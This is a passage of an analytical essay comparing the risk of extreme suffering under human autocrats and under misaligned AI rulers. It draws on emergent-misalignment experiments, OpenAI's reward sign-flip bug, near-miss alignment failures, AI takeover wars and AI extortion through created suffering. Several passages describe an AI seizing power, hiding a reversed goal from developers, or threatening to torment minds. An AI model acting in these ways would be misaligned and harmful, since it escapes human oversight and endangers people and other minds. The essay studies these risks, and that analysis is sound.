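Spite also needn't involve suffering. Buhler explains that, on a literal reading of the definitions, a spiteful agent cares whether its victim's preferences are frustrated, while a sadist cares what the victim feels. A spiteful AI might be satisfied with defeating its victim painlessly, or be just as keen to thwart a machine that felt nothing. Sadism and spite are correlated in humans, and most human spite seems to aim at making the victim feel bad. There is no strong reason to expect the same in AI systems, whose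 spite would have a different origin. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* summarises Taylor's 2025 research agenda for the Center, which covers a wider group of dangerous traits that includes vengefulness, heavy punishment of wrongdoers and a tendency to escalate conflicts.

### Who gains power

Malevolent people have often become rulers. Althaus and Baumann list Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and several others as dictators who clearly had strong malevolent traits. They also cite research suggesting that such traits are unusually common among business, military and political leaders. Narcissistic and manipulative people often crave power and fame, and ruthlessness can help them get both.

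Fanatics have often succeeded too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that fanatical groups and governments were responsible for 69 per cent of the deaths in episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than half a million people. Many fanatics came to power through coups or revolutions, helped by loyal followers and a willingness to use terror. The leaders of fanatical movements almost always had strong dark traits as well.

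A list of famous tyrants can't show how common malevolence is among rulers, because people remember these men for their atrocities. The diagnoses also rely on biographies, often by authors with good reason to hate their subject. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, Habryka argues that people regularly exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are. "CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what someone would want if they knew more, thought for longer and became wiser. Habryka would rather an AI carried out Putin's extrapolated wishes than those of a current language model left to itself.

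He accepts that cruel people are somewhat more likely to end up running autocracies, but thinks competence matters far more. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, while picking someone from the worst tenth of humanity takes only 3.3. Most of the selection can therefore be for other traits, such as competence.

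Rulers could be selected mostly for competence and still be much more likely than other people to be sadistic. If rulers always came from the worst tenth of people, a trait found only in that tenth would be ten times as common among rulers as in the general population.

AI could change who can seize power. A fanatic has an advantage when a coup needs thousands of people willing to kill and die for it. If obedient AI systems can take their place, a merely greedy or ambitious person could seize power without followers. This would widen the pool of possible rulers and perhaps make the average one less fanatical. But it would also replace the officers and officials who might refuse a cruel order.

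Nothing similar selects for cruelty among AI systems that take over, at least if their goals are alien. Controlling the world would help a system make measuring sticks as much as it would help one torture people. The emergent-misalignment experiments suggest an exception, because the retrained models talked about dominating humans as well as harming them. The two tendencies seem to occur together in a villainous character. If AI systems took over because they had learned to behave like villains, those that seized power would be crueller than misaligned systems in general.

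### Whether a secure ruler would stay cruel

Much of what dictators do may not reflect what they want. A dictator depends on a small group of powerful supporters, so he has to buy them off, crush rivals and frighten everyone else. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. With obedient AI systems and no rivals, a ruler wouldn't need to do any of this. He might still want admiration, but people can admire him without suffering.

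This is a good reason not to infer a dictator's ultimate values directly from his crimes. However, some historical cruelty seems to have gone beyond what staying in power required. Public executioners developed methods that prolonged agony, and torture in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prisons was often more intense and widespread than was useful for deterring opponents or extracting information. Some of the excess may have come from officials competing to look loyal. One commenter on Habryka's post added that Stalin and the Kims in North Korea became more brutal once nobody could check them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if insecurity were the main cause. But Stalin always had potential rivals and may never have felt secure.

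Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought that many people enjoy terrorising others in a way that admiration can't replace. Someone else suggested that these people really want the feeling, which technology could supply without victims, and that they would probably stop if hurting people began to make them feel awful. Habryka didn't think supplying the feeling would work for most people, because people usually want their preferences satisfied in reality and not just the feeling of satisfaction. That reasoning also counts against his own position, since a sadist may insist on real victims.

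### Whether the wish survives reflection

Even a needlessly cruel ruler might eventually change his mind. Some people hope for a "long reflection", in which humanity thinks carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus worries most about malevolence and fanaticism, partly because both can resist this process. Some people with malevolent traits would remove them if they could, but others see empathy as weakness. Fanatics may be even harder to change, because their ideologies treat doubt as evil.

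Some people have thought seriously about eternal torment and still approved of it. Althaus quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", and Jonathan Edwards, who believed that the sight of hell would make the saints happier forever. But both believed God had decreed this punishment. No serious theologian seems to have proposed that humans build a hell, and most would probably call the idea blasphemous. A ruler who approved of hell only because they believed God had created it should stop approving if they learned that God had not.

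Ruthenis thought that the approval might outlast the belief. Someone who grows up thinking that a just world contains a hell may come to want hell for its own sake. Another commenter pointed out that a ruler with a superintelligent AI would have nearly godlike powers and might conclude that judging sinners was now his job.

Habryka expects almost anyone whose mind is intact to give up important false beliefs, because true beliefs are so useful. He also thinks the fanatical dedication needed to ruin the future is hard to combine with holding power, which requires clear thinking. Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to be counterexamples to this second claim, because they all kept fanatical beliefs while being extremely good at politics. They could think practically about armies and rivals without applying the same standards to their ideology.

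*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical leader of a theocratic state who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To change his mind, the AI would have to persuade him that his most cherished beliefs were false and that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his interests as he saw them might spare him this by changing the world to fit his beliefs. It might even build a hell without being ordered to, because he expected one to exist.

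He might also never reflect on his values. Habryka finds this hard to believe of someone like Putin, who understands how useful intelligence is and could have millennia to increase his own. A commenter replied that Putin could become far more intelligent and better informed without questioning what he wants. His present values would give him reason to protect them from change. This reply seems right, since a ruler could use greater intelligence just to get what he already wanted.

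A ruler could protect a personal hatred in the same way. One commenter described a ruler who hates a man called Bob so much that no amount of pain is enough. Habryka thought this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse after thinking about it. The commenter agreed that some would want to be rid of the hatred, but said others would notice that letting go of it would end Bob's pain, and would make sure their reflection never led them to do so. Such a ruler resembles Gibbard's coherent Caligula, except that he has to protect his cruelty from the rest of his character.

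An AI ruler that wanted suffering would have the same reason to protect its goal, and might have no friendships or conscience to conflict with it. But if its cruelty were only a character picked up from a few thousand training examples, the AI might lose it as easily as the models that OpenAI restored did. We can't tell from the experiments so far which is more likely in a system that has reasoned about its own goals for years.

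### How far the cruelty would spread

Habryka thinks the strongest objection to his view is that a ruler might torture his enemies forever. He answers that the torture would stay local. A ruler who hates Bob can keep Bob on Earth in agony, and do the same to a thousand other enemies, while trillions of people flourish elsewhere. For the suffering to outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create new victims. Making trillions of copies of Bob would require unusual views about what Bob is and why more copies would make the revenge better.

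But cruelty confined to a small place can still cause vast suffering if it lasts long enough. About a hundred billion humans have ever been born. If they lived for 30 years on average, they have lived three trillion years in total. A thousand prisoners in torment would reach that total in three billion years, or in 3,000 years if they were digital minds running a million times faster than a human brain. Even a fairly small private prison could therefore contain more suffering than all of human history. Whether the good elsewhere would outweigh it depends on how much weight suffering is given, and one commenter said they would prefer no future at all.

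The good elsewhere might not exist either. Ruthenis imagined a selfish dictator who stores nearly all the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keeps only a small court, whose members live and die as he pleases. The terror would then be about as extensive as anything good in that future. Habryka replied that most people want children, and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. That is a fair point about most people, but a dictator who never dies may see his heirs as rivals.

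Someone who loved cruelty for its own sake would be more dangerous than someone who hated Bob. One commenter expected such a ruler to want endless new kinds of torment and to share them with the people he loved. Habryka agreed that his argument was weaker here, but said that such minds are extremely rare and gave Putin about a 3 per cent chance of having one. He also suspected that minds designed purely as targets for terror might not really suffer. That might satisfy a ruler who wanted only the appearance of fear, but a sadist in Buhler's sense wants real suffering and would probably check whether the minds felt it.

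Ideology is more likely than personal malevolence to make a ruler harm a great many people rather than a few. Malevolent people are mostly self-centred and opportunistic, so their cruelty tends to follow their own grudges and pleasures. An ideology can apply to everyone. If heretics deserve torment, they deserve it even if they live far away, have never met the ruler or haven't been born yet. A fanatic who believed this would think it unjust for heretics to live happily in a distant galaxy. People who act on principle are also more likely to care about how many people they affect, which is admirable when they want to relieve suffering but makes them more dangerous when they want to inflict it.

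A fanatic with total power might eventually run out of heretics, because he could control what every new person believed, but he could keep punishing those he had already condemned. Members of the ruling group might also compete to prove their devotion by demanding harsher punishments and finding new enemies, as happened in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls this competition far-fetched as a source of endless suffering, and it seems less likely under a single secure ruler whom nobody needs to impress.

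An AI system that wanted suffering might be less likely than a human to stop at a few victims. Human cruelty usually has a particular target, and appetite, boredom or affection can interrupt it. An AI system's goal might have no such limits, and a system that wanted more suffering in general would have a reason to use every galaxy it could reach. If the system had learned its goal by copying a human villain, it might also have picked up the villain's narrow grudges.

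### Which ruler is the greater danger

Human autocracy seems to carry more risk of a ruler who wants suffering. We know that some humans want others to suffer, that such people have gained power, and that some of them sincerely believed their cruelty was right. For AI systems, we have strange answers from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, and a plausible argument about spite. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* similarly concludes that the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from misaligned AI.

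The gap in risk between human and AI rulers could be smaller than the difference in motives suggests, because AI cruelty might spread further. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of human autocrats would want extreme suffering, that half of these would still want it after whatever reflection they did, and that a tenth of those would extend it across the universe. The risk would be 0.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent of AI rulers wanted extreme suffering, but half of these kept the wish and half of those extended it, the risk would be 0.25 per cent. AI rulers would be a tenth as likely to want suffering at first, but half as likely to spread it across the universe. If 3 per cent of AI rulers wanted it at first, perhaps because failed training often produced malevolent AIs, their risk would be 0.75 per cent, higher than that of human autocrats.

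Developers could also pass their own cruelty on to an AI system. For example, a fanatical group might train one on its ideology and then lose control of it. This would be an AI takeover, but the victims would suffer for human reasons. The AI could be dangerous even if it learned the ideology inaccurately, since a distorted idea of who deserves torment could be worse than the original.

Agreement about suffering is widespread, and in every country in the survey, most people did not meet the conditions for wanting an eternal hell. But a majority can restrain a minority only if it has some power, such as the power to vote against cruel policies, refuse to carry them out, or offer something in exchange for dropping them. Even in a world with many powers, as Althaus notes, altruists would find it harder to make deals with people who positively value suffering than with people who are merely selfish.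 Under a sole ruler, the majority would have no bargaining power, because he could take whatever it had to offer.

Suppose that 12 per cent of people would create a hell if they could. If one person chosen at random ruled the world, there would be a 12 per cent chance of a hell. If ten people chosen at random ruled together and needed six votes to create one, the chance would be about 0.04 per cent. Public opinion is the same in both cases. A real ruling group would be less safe than these ten strangers, because people who plan a coup choose one another, and the most ruthless member might remove the rest.

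## Suffering from indifference, error and threats

Few people who eat meat want farm animals to suffer, but the animals suffer anyway. A ruler could similarly cause suffering on a far larger scale without hatred or love of cruelty. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such risks "incidental" because the suffering is an unintended consequence of pursuing some other large goal. It calls risks of intentional harm by powerful agents "agential". Carrying out a threat counts as agential, even if the threatener takes no pleasure in it and would much rather have had its demand met.

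### Workers and simulations

Evolution produced pain to make animals avoid injury, so Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to do this. An AI that had taken over might need huge numbers of workers, either robots or programs without bodies, and might build them to feel pain if that was the most efficient way to keep them on task. Humans evolved empathy because they depended on one another, but an AI with no rivals depends on nobody, so it might also have no sympathy for its workers.

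Such workers might feel very little pleasure. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions produce urges to act in specific ways, as fear makes us want to escape, while positive emotions such as joy encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. Sotala and Gloor infer that a ruler who wanted workers to do fixed tasks, without gaining any resources of their own, would have more use for fear than for joy.

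The weak point of this argument is that the simplest solution for evolution may not be the most efficient one for a superintelligence. Evolution could only modify existing animals, but an engineer can design a mind from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could be motivated entirely by differences between greater and lesser pleasures. Machines can also correct errors without feeling anything, as a thermostat presumably does. Nobody knows whether either approach would work as well as pain in minds that can do difficult work.

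Suffering could also come from research. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them to learn about human psychology, and then delete them. It might rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it was to meet other civilisations, which would repeat the suffering of wild animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". Most AI systems would have a reason to stop once they had learned enough, since simulations use resources. But a system with an easy goal, such as protecting one object, could use nearly all its remaining resources to simulate possible dangers.

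Whether a human autocrat and an indifferent AI would act differently depends on how much output they would lose by avoiding the suffering. If painless workers were also the best workers, both rulers would use them. If painless workers produced only half as much, a human ruler who disliked suffering slightly would probably accept the pain, and the AI certainly would. They would act differently if the painless design reduced output only a little, as in the earlier example of a redesign that reduces it by a millionth. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach, a millionth of total output is the output of 20,000 galaxies. Most human rulers would hardly notice that loss, but an AI that wanted only measuring sticks would keep the pain to avoid it.

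Agreement on preventing suffering when that takes few resources is therefore an advantage of human rule, but some AI rulers might share it. Davidson expects training in kindness to have some effect even on AI systems that waste much of the future, and a very slight aversion to suffering would justify giving up a millionth of their resources to prevent it. Some human autocrats, such as psychopaths, might have no such aversion.

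Even a ruler who sincerely thinks suffering is bad might decide that other goals matter more than preventing it. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI with roughly classical utilitarian goals that wants to settle space quickly. Bostrom once suggested that each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. By that figure, if developing painless robots took an extra year, the AI would count the delay as a loss of about 3 × 10^21 lives, and might send robots that suffer instead. A human ruler with less ambitious goals might wait for the painless robots.

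On the other hand, a human ruler would have reasons to create minds that wouldn't apply to a measuring-stick maximiser. Players of today's computer games often kill thousands of computer-controlled characters. If future characters could suffer, a popular game could contain far more victims than players. A human autocrat might also want servants, courtiers and worshippers, or give each of his supporters a galaxy without checking what they did there. Sotala and Gloor think that giving everyone alive a planet or galaxy without rules would practically guarantee widespread cruelty by some of them. Giving galaxies to a few hundred supporters would carry the same risk on a smaller scale, although the supporters might be crueller than average.

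### Factory farming as a test

Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and has since grown to the scale described earlier. Forethought adds that people now eat much more meat and keep animals in worse conditions. Factory farming should have been hard to establish if a weak but widespread aversion to suffering reliably led people to prevent it when doing so took little sacrifice.

Factory farming persists partly because no single shopper can end it. Each would give up something they enjoy and spare only a few animals. But an autocrat could end it with one order and supply an equally good substitute. In this respect, factory farming makes human rule look worse than it might be.

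But other causes would remain. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue that people become numb to the suffering of large numbers of victims and feel little responsibility for harms they fail to prevent. An autocrat with a quadrillion workers in distant galaxies would have both problems in an extreme form. Doubt about whether the victims can suffer doesn't fully explain such indifference either. Slave traders shipped close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, even though those people could say that they were suffering.

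Ben West is more hopeful. He thinks people who cause suffering for convenience are generally "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, factory farming could disappear without anyone becoming kinder. Machines have similarly reduced the demand for forced labour. West accepts that efficiency could also lead to new kinds of suffering, such as that of conscious characters in games.

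West's argument is a reason for optimism, but not a reason to prefer human rule to AI rule. An indifferent AI would also switch to a painless method if it was cheaper. To show that human aversion to suffering matters, we would need cases where people accepted a small extra cost to reduce suffering. One such case is the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for laying hens, which took effect in 2012 even though eggs from caged hens were cheaper. But that ban followed years of campaigning, and an autocrat could ignore or silence the campaigners.

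So factory farming suggests that a human autocrat might allow a great deal of suffering he could easily prevent, particularly if nobody forced him to think about it. He would still be more likely to act than an AI that didn't care at all. His decision might depend on something as minor as whether an adviser mentioned the problem.

### Which digital minds can suffer

Scientific agreement that a being can suffer does not always protect it. According to Sotala and Gloor, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of pain. People still farm billions of chickens, which are vertebrates.

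There is no similar agreement about digital minds. If very simple algorithms can suffer, a ruler who pays no attention to the issue could accidentally create suffering almost everywhere. Suffering would be less common if it needs something more specific, such as the kind of self-model that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes (roughly, a mind's picture of itself as a subject that things happen to).

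A careful ruler could allow for this doubt. Suppose he would give up a thousandth of his output to spare workers he knew were in agony, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that his digital workers feel anything. He should then be willing to give up one part in 100,000 to spare them. The redesign that reduces output by a millionth requires only a tenth of that, so doubt alone would not excuse him from ordering it.

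People tend to treat a small chance that a mind can suffer as zero, especially when the answer might be inconvenient. A human autocrat could ask his AI advisers which minds suffer, but he might prefer not to know, or might have trained them to say that machines feel nothing. An AI ruler might understand digital minds much better than any human does and still not care about them.

A ruler's indifference to some kinds of suffering could do more harm if his AI systems were obedient. Sotala and Gloor warn that a superintelligence programmed to care only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like ours, could be indifferent to suffering in every other kind of mind. If a human autocrat had such narrow concerns, his AI systems would apply them across the universe. Those systems would also do most of the work, so they might be the largest group of victims.

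### Near misses

An AI that aims to make measuring sticks would fill the universe with objects that can't suffer, but one that aims to make happy people and misunderstands happiness might fill it with minds that do suffer. On his website, Reducing Suffering, the researcher Brian Tomasik calls this kind of failure a "near miss", because developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values but the remaining error is disastrous.

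In one of his examples, humans ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, and it creates slightly abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering is accidental, so each creature would suffer far less than a victim of deliberate torture, but there could be an astronomical number of them.

An AI could also learn a real human value and give it too much weight. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia during childbirth because they thought it might cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Sotala and Gloor mention this as an example of a value that a flawed learning process could exaggerate. An AI that learned from such people could know that childbirth hurts and still withhold pain relief.

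Tomasik calls his worst case SignFlip. An AI has a perfect mathematical description of human values, *V*, and is supposed to maximize it. A cosmic ray then flips the sign of its goal, so it maximizes −*V* instead. By definition, this would produce the worst future humans can imagine, or at least the worst one the AI could bring about. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory could guard against cosmic rays. Programmers might also get a minus sign wrong, but he thinks having independent teams specify the goal could reduce this risk.

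He also uses it to show how giving an AI concern about suffering could backfire. Suppose the future would otherwise contain one millionth of the maximum suffering physically possible. An AI that cared about suffering could remove at most that millionth, but a flipped AI would create the maximum. If giving an AI this concern carried more than a one-in-a-million chance of a flip, the expected harm would exceed the expected benefit. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has informally put the chance of an AI maximising the opposite of human values at about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. Even the low end, 1 in 300,000, is above one in a million.

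These numbers are too speculative to act on. The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, and Kokotajlo's figure is a guess about a type of AI that may never exist. Tomasik thinks concern for suffering is probably good among people who can study these problems, but he is less sure that developers should try to write it explicitly into an AI's goals.

He compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as tax rates increase. With no alignment research, an AI would have goals so far from human ones that a near miss would be almost impossible, and with perfect research there would be no miss. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so a little progress could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

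The curve covers only near misses, and Tomasik doubts that they cause more suffering overall than complete indifference. An AI that had mostly learned human values might know not to create minds in the worst agony, while an indifferent AI that wanted measuring sticks would have no objection to simulating torture if it learned something useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created very few minds capable of feeling anything.

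Near misses seem more likely under AI rule than human rule. Future generations of humans could also drift towards bad values, but Tomasik expects basic human instincts to prevent the worst kinds of drift. Most people seem unlikely to want as much suffering as physics allows, although the survey about hell found that some want a great deal of it for the wicked. An AI that lacked those human instincts might understand that its developers had made a mistake and not care.

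A human autocrat's AI systems could misunderstand his orders too, but if they obey him, he could order them to stop once he noticed the mistake. This safeguard is weaker over long distances. If he sends machines to a distant galaxy with instructions to create happy people, he may not learn about a mistake for millions of years, and his order to stop would take millions more to arrive.

### OpenAI's sign error

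Sign errors have already happened, although not in systems powerful enough to be dangerous. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes one at OpenAI. Researchers wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four possible continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a separate system that predicts how much people will like a piece of text. They then trained GPT-2 to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

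A model trained only for high scores may start writing nonsense that the reward model rates highly. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from GPT-2's original way of writing. Ideally, the trained model writes a continuation *y* with probability proportional to ρ(*y*) × e^(*r*/β), where ρ(*y*) is the probability that the original GPT-2 would have written it, *r* is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

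Suppose the original model was equally likely to write two continuations, one with a score of 1 and the other with a score of −1. If β is 0.5, the ideal trained model is e^4, or about 55, times as likely to write the first as the second. If the sign of *r* is wrong, it is about 55 times as likely to write the second, and it still writes fluently because ρ hasn't changed.

This is roughly what happened when OpenAI's researchers reorganised their code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have led to gibberish, because it would also have turned the penalty for abandoning natural language into a reward. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still worked. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem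 only after training had finished. They suggested letting anyone rating the text stop the training, much as workers can pull a cord to stop Toyota's production lines.

The incident shows that a reversed goal can produce competent behaviour rather than a harmless breakdown. It is weaker evidence that a reversed AI would torture people, because the model wrote what its raters disliked most, which was pornography. A reversed goal leads to extreme suffering only if the original goal treated extreme suffering as the worst thing possible. Developers would also notice immediately if a new model wrote only obscenities, so an error like this could survive until a takeover only if it were much less obvious or the model hid it.

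More recent work has found that a reward model's preferences can reverse without a programming error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an advanced reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven others. The same data affected the underlying language model less completely. Since developers use reward models to train other systems, a reversed model could pass its preferences on to them. But the researchers chose harmful data deliberately, and preferring the worse of two answers is far from having a goal of causing suffering.

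Sotala and Gloor describe a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for making such reversals safer. Developers would never give the AI a full description of human values, so it would lack the information to work out which futures people consider worse than death, and reversing its goal wouldn't lead it to them. This seems harder for systems trained on human writing, because those systems already contain detailed descriptions of what people dread. Developers might still be able to keep that knowledge separate from the systems' goals.

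Agreement about what is bad could make an error more dangerous. If all humans agree about what is worst, an AI can learn it accurately. If an error then led the AI to create that outcome, it would do so more effectively than an AI that had learned a confused mixture of opinions.

### Weaker superintelligence

A less capable AI could also cause more suffering. *Less Capable Misaligned ASIs Imply More Suffering*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues this about artificial superintelligence (ASI), assuming that the AI is misaligned and will eventually defeat humanity. A very capable AI might kill everyone within days, while a barely superhuman one might have to fight a long war.

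After the war, the weaker AI might still need people. The post compares this to farming, where humans raise animals for meat and leather because they can't yet make good enough substitutes cheaply. Humans also breed dogs into painful shapes because they can't build anything that provides the same companionship. An AI that had learned a distorted version of human values might want something like human company or approval. A very capable AI could build a substitute, but a weaker one would have to use real people and alter them to suit its wishes.

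This argument is plausible for people alive during a takeover, but the scale of the suffering is limited. If all eight billion people suffered throughout a ten-year war, that would be 80 billion years of suffering. On the estimate used earlier, all humans so far have lived a total of about three trillion years. The war would be among the worst events in history but wouldn't by itself be an s-risk. A weak AI would also probably improve and eventually stop needing people.

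A commenter pointed out that the substitutes engineered by the more capable AI could suffer too, if they were sentient. They could far outnumber humans, in which case greater capability would increase total suffering. Another commenter noted that the argument doesn't apply to an AI that wants people to suffer. In reply, someone argued that such an AI's capability at takeover would hardly matter, because a weak AI would become a strong one and the suffering during the transition would be a negligible part of the total.

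The post concludes that delaying an alignment failure is useful even if the failure is inevitable, because the AI would be more capable by then. The strongest objection to this advice, according to the post's author, is that a weak AI might try to take over and fail, warning people in time to prevent a later takeover.

Some of the same reasoning applies to human autocrats. An autocrat who took power with relatively weak AI systems would still need human soldiers and workers, and might treat them badly to keep them obedient. Better AI would remove the need for them. But many people want company or admiration from real humans, so an autocrat might keep real subjects even if perfect substitutes were available.

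### How threats work

Threats differ from trade because the victim would be better off if the other party didn't exist. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

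Alice has power over Bob because he cares about animals. Suppose she demands resources that he values at 5 units and threatens to create 10 units of suffering if he refuses. He should give in if his weight on suffering, multiplied by 10 and by the chance that she will carry out the threat, is more than 5. With a weight of 1, he should give in when that chance is above 50 per cent, and with a weight of 10, when it is above 5 per cent. If his weight is zero, he should never give in, and Alice has no reason to threaten him.

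An AI that is indifferent to suffering is therefore immune to this kind of threat, although someone could still threaten to destroy its measuring sticks. A ruler who will give up only a little to prevent suffering can lose only a little to each threat, while one who puts preventing suffering above everything else might hand over almost anything. The strongest agreement about suffering would be the most reassuring in a ruler with no rivals, but it also gives an enemy the most leverage. Forethought thinks threats to cause harm are generally more worrying than threats to withhold or destroy something good, because they put more pressure on the victim for the same sacrifice by the threatener.

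A threatener may have reason to carry out a threat after the victim has refused, even though doing so uses resources for no immediate gain, because people won't believe a threatener who never follows through. Alice could make her threat believable by building a machine that automatically carries it out if Bob refuses. Bob could build one that automatically refuses. If each does so before learning about the other's machine, the animals suffer, although neither Alice nor Bob wanted that.

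Threats need at least two powers, so a secure sole ruler would face none on Earth. They could still matter while several groups were competing for control, if a ruling group of humans or AI systems split, or if the ruler later met another civilisation. If none of the powers cared about suffering, they would threaten one another with other things. Threats to cause suffering are a danger when one side cares about suffering and another doesn't.

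A misaligned AI could use suffering to threaten its opponents before its takeover is complete. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence in conflict with someone who cares about suffering might create large numbers of suffering minds to extort them. A human autocrat could do the same to his opponents, and could force his AI systems to carry out threats that human officers might refuse to carry out. He might find this unpleasant, though, whereas an indifferent AI wouldn't.

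### How much damage executed threats could do

Forethought gives an example in which 1 per cent of all resources go to executed threats. Suppose the other 99 per cent go to the best possible use, and each unit of resources used for threats creates as much suffering as the best use creates good. If suffering and good count equally, the future's value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. This is 2 percentage points less than a perfect future, because the threats use up resources that could have done good and also create suffering.

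If suffering counts 100 times as much, the value is 0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01, so the future is slightly worse than extinction even though almost everything in it is wonderful. The future and extinction are equally good if suffering counts 99 times as much.

But these figures hold only if everyone except the threateners uses their resources perfectly. MacAskill expects most futures to achieve less than a tenth of the possible value even without a takeover. The table therefore also includes a case in which the other 99 per cent of resources produce a tenth of the value they could.

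| Weight on suffering | Other resources used perfectly | Other resources achieve a tenth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 98% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 89% | −0.1% |
| 100 | −1% | −90.1% |

In the second case, a weight of 10 is enough to make the future worse than extinction. That is the top of the range MacAskill suggested for bads under moral uncertainty. A small number of threats could therefore make a fairly ordinary future negative, even without an extreme view about suffering.

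Nobody knows whether 1 per cent is realistic. It may be far too high, particularly if most threats lead to payment or if threateners do not use the most efficient forms of torment. But payments also cause losses. People who care about others would probably make fewer threats, so successful extortion would move resources from them to people who care less.

Laws against blackmail might help in a world with several powers, but Forethought doubts that a legal system could easily prevent every harmful threat. Existing laws mostly forbid threats to do things that are already illegal, and many harms to animals or digital minds might be legal. A sole ruler could disarm everyone else, so a complete takeover by either an AI or a human would in that respect be safer than a world in which many groups could make threats.

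### Redirecting threats and avoiding conflict

Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), which Forethought cites, proposes making executed threats harmless by giving an AI an extra goal that nobody otherwise cares about. Threats against this goal should be as effective as threats against the AI's real goals. For example, Bob could have an AI bargain for him and make it as averse to metal spheres of a particular size as he is to animal suffering. Alice could then threaten to make these spheres. If the threat failed and she carried it out, no animals would suffer.

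This works only if Alice is willing to change her target. Bob's AI must give in to threats about spheres exactly when it would have given in to threats about animals. Alice will go back to threatening animals if it gives in less often, and Bob will lose more resources if it gives in more often. Alice also has to believe the new goal is real, and making spheres must not take more resources than hurting animals would. The method doesn't stop extortion, and Bob may still have to give up resources.

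Jesse Clifton's 2019 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk also discusses surrogate goals but covers conflict more broadly. Two sides often fight even though a peaceful agreement would leave both better off, because neither can prove how strong it is or trust the other to keep its word. AI systems might be able to verify facts about one another and make binding promises in ways that human governments can't. Clifton proposes research on how to use these abilities to make agreements, and on how to train and supervise AI systems so that they bargain peacefully. The same abilities could make threats more credible, so norms against extortion would have to develop alongside them.

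Seemingly safe goals can also invite threats. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simpler fallback goal in case its main goal is faulty. If the fallback goal were reducing suffering, other superintelligent systems could create suffering to control the AI. Yudkowsky's proposal to leave out a full description of human values would help, because an AI that didn't represent the worst futures would be harder to threaten with them.

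Forethought says that there is little public writing on threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely. This makes it hard to judge how well these remedies would work against a clever opponent.

### Who would handle threats better

Davidson expects AI rulers to handle threats better than human rulers, unless the humans follow AI advice. That exception seems right about knowledge, since an autocrat's AI advisers could understand bargaining as well as any AI ruler, but it is less convincing about behaviour under pressure.

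A policy of refusing to give in to threats works best if people who might make them know about the policy beforehand and believe that it will last. An AI might be able to prove that its policy will last by showing how it makes decisions. A human autocrat could say that he will never give in, then change his mind when someone threatens a person he loves. He could also become angry and retaliate against the advice of his own systems.

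A human autocrat could solve the problem by putting an AI in charge of all negotiations and giving up the power to overrule it. Someone who has just seized control of the world may be unwilling to do that. If he keeps the power to interfere, a threatener can ignore the AI and put pressure on him directly. So he could match an AI ruler's competence only by giving up some of the control that makes him an autocrat.

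Competence also can't prevent every disaster. Two superintelligent systems might each gain an advantage by committing before they know what the other has done. Both could understand the danger and still make incompatible commitments. Surrogate goals might limit the damage if both systems had adopted them in time.

A competent ruler protects only what that ruler values. An AI that cared about suffering and bargained well would be safer than a careless human who cared about it equally, but an AI that valued only measuring sticks would use its skill to protect measuring sticks. If that AI met a civilisation that cared about suffering, it might be very good at threatening to cause suffering, and it would lose only resources by carrying out the threats. A human autocrat would be easier to extort but usually more reluctant to torture anyone as a bargaining tactic. Neither difference would matter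 much if no rivals remained and no other civilisation were within reach.

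## Weighing lost value and extreme suffering together

Suppose a human autocrat would achieve more positive value than a misaligned AI but also cause more suffering. Two people could then agree on every fact about the rulers and still disagree about which is worse, because they weigh suffering differently.

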